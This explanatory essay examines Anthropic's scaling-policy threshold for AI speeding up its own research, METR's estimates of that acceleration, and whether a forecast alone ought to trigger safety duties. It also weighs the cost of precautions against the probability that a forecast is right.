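Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, sets a threshold for models that can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. The policy also covers research in fields such as energy, robotics and weapons, but for now Anthropic evaluates only AI research and development (R&D), partly because it is "more tractable to assess" and partly because faster AI research could bring every other danger sooner.

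A model would meet the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold can also be met without such a model, if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate. Anthropic compares this pace with what it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely.

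"Double" means making two years' ordinary progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, a company whose computing power and algorithms together ordinarily improve ninefold a year would need an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9) in one year. The policy distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity, which would usually speed up progress less.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much research labour must increase to double the pace of AI progress. Progress also depends on computing power, so if computing power keeps growing at the same rate, algorithms must improve about two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If these matter equally, labour must increase by the square of that speedup, or about four to nine times. Later discoveries are harder, so Cotra suggests that the figure may now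 be about ten. Anthropic staff informally reported about twelve. The agreement is weak evidence, because the calculation depends on several choices that could have been made differently and people are poor judges of their own productivity.

#### What METR found

In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's evidence in a February report did not adequately support the report's conclusion about automated research, partly because the staff survey was small and its questions were too coarse. METR got much better access between August and October. Its researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data about released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

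They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Lorica reports that the estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other laboratories' models are included.

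Outsiders can't fully check this work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that its researchers found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not remove the uncertainty in the public estimate.

METR also reviewed Anthropic's August conclusions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had described the acceleration as less than a factor of two. Zinner (2026) recounts in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private figures. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations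 still leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by then. With an uncertainty as wide as the one in METR's later estimate, 1.97 is indistinguishable from 2.03, which would meet the threshold.

#### Met by expectation

On 9 November, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not seem to meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, it told investors in a filing that the company had met the threshold. It based this decision on its overall pace and its forecasts for future models, and explicitly not on its observations of current ones. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about the direction of the company's research.

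Four days before the filing, Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, had gone further and judged from observed progress that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. So relying on a forecast may have made little practical difference, since a less cautious reading of the same data would have led to the same answer. But Anthropic has now acted on the principle that expecting to cross the threshold is enough.

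### Can a forecast trigger a duty?

The main argument for allowing it is that waiting for confirmation delays the duty. If a company needs six months of results to confirm that its progress has doubled, it will have made a year's progress at the old rate before the duty begins. On 2 November, Anthropic added to its filing that it had in the past failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened.

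Waiting for observations may also become less reliable. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, another METR publication, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (20 November 2026) warned that the relevant abilities were getting harder to measure. A rule that accepted only measured progress could then fail just when models were improving fastest.

Forecasts can also be wrong, and are sometimes dangerously low. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face incident, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. A duty that depended on this forecast would have started too late. A rule that accepts either a measurement or a forecast partly protects against this, because a high measurement triggers the duty even when the forecast is low.

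Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies less to this forecast than to extinction, because Anthropic can extrapolate from a series of past models and will know within months whether it was right. Narayanan and Kapoor's later point about verifiable tasks is a bigger problem, because METR's estimate mostly concerns tasks with clear answers. The forecast could come true on benchmarks while research that requires judgement speeds up much less.

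How accurate a forecast needs to be depends on the decision it informs. Suppose a precaution costs C and, if the forecast is true, would avert harm worth H. It is worth taking when the probability of the forecast exceeds C/H. For example, using invented figures, if better record-keeping costs $20 million and would avert $1 billion of harm, it is worth doing when the probability is above 2%. If a pause costs $5 billion and would avert $10 billion, the probability has to be above 50%. A company that could only place the probability between 10% and 80% could justify the record-keeping but couldn't tell whether the pause was worthwhile.

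Most of what Anthropic plans to do at its threshold is relatively inexpensive. It intends to log all critical AI development and search the logs for security threats, assess its models' alignment systematically, and publish its findings subject to outside review. It also plans ambitious security research, which could be expensive. Anthropic recommends more for the industry as a whole, including strong arguments that even a malicious employee could not use the models to cause a catastrophe. It does not commit to meeting those recommendations on its own, and crossing the threshold doesn't oblige it to pause. A forecast seems an adequate basis for duties this mild, but it would be a poor basis for a regulator's order to stop development unless outsiders had examined the forecast.

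A developer could also escape a duty by expecting less progress, or by not writing its expectations down. Barnett and Thiergart's proposed remedy for tests would also suit forecasts. The company would declare its prediction and reasons before the event, show them to an independent reviewer, and later publish how the prediction turned out. Anthropic has done only part of this. METR saw forecasts for future models but could not publish them, and the filing doesn't say which models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Without those details, nobody could later show from the public record that the forecast had been wrong.
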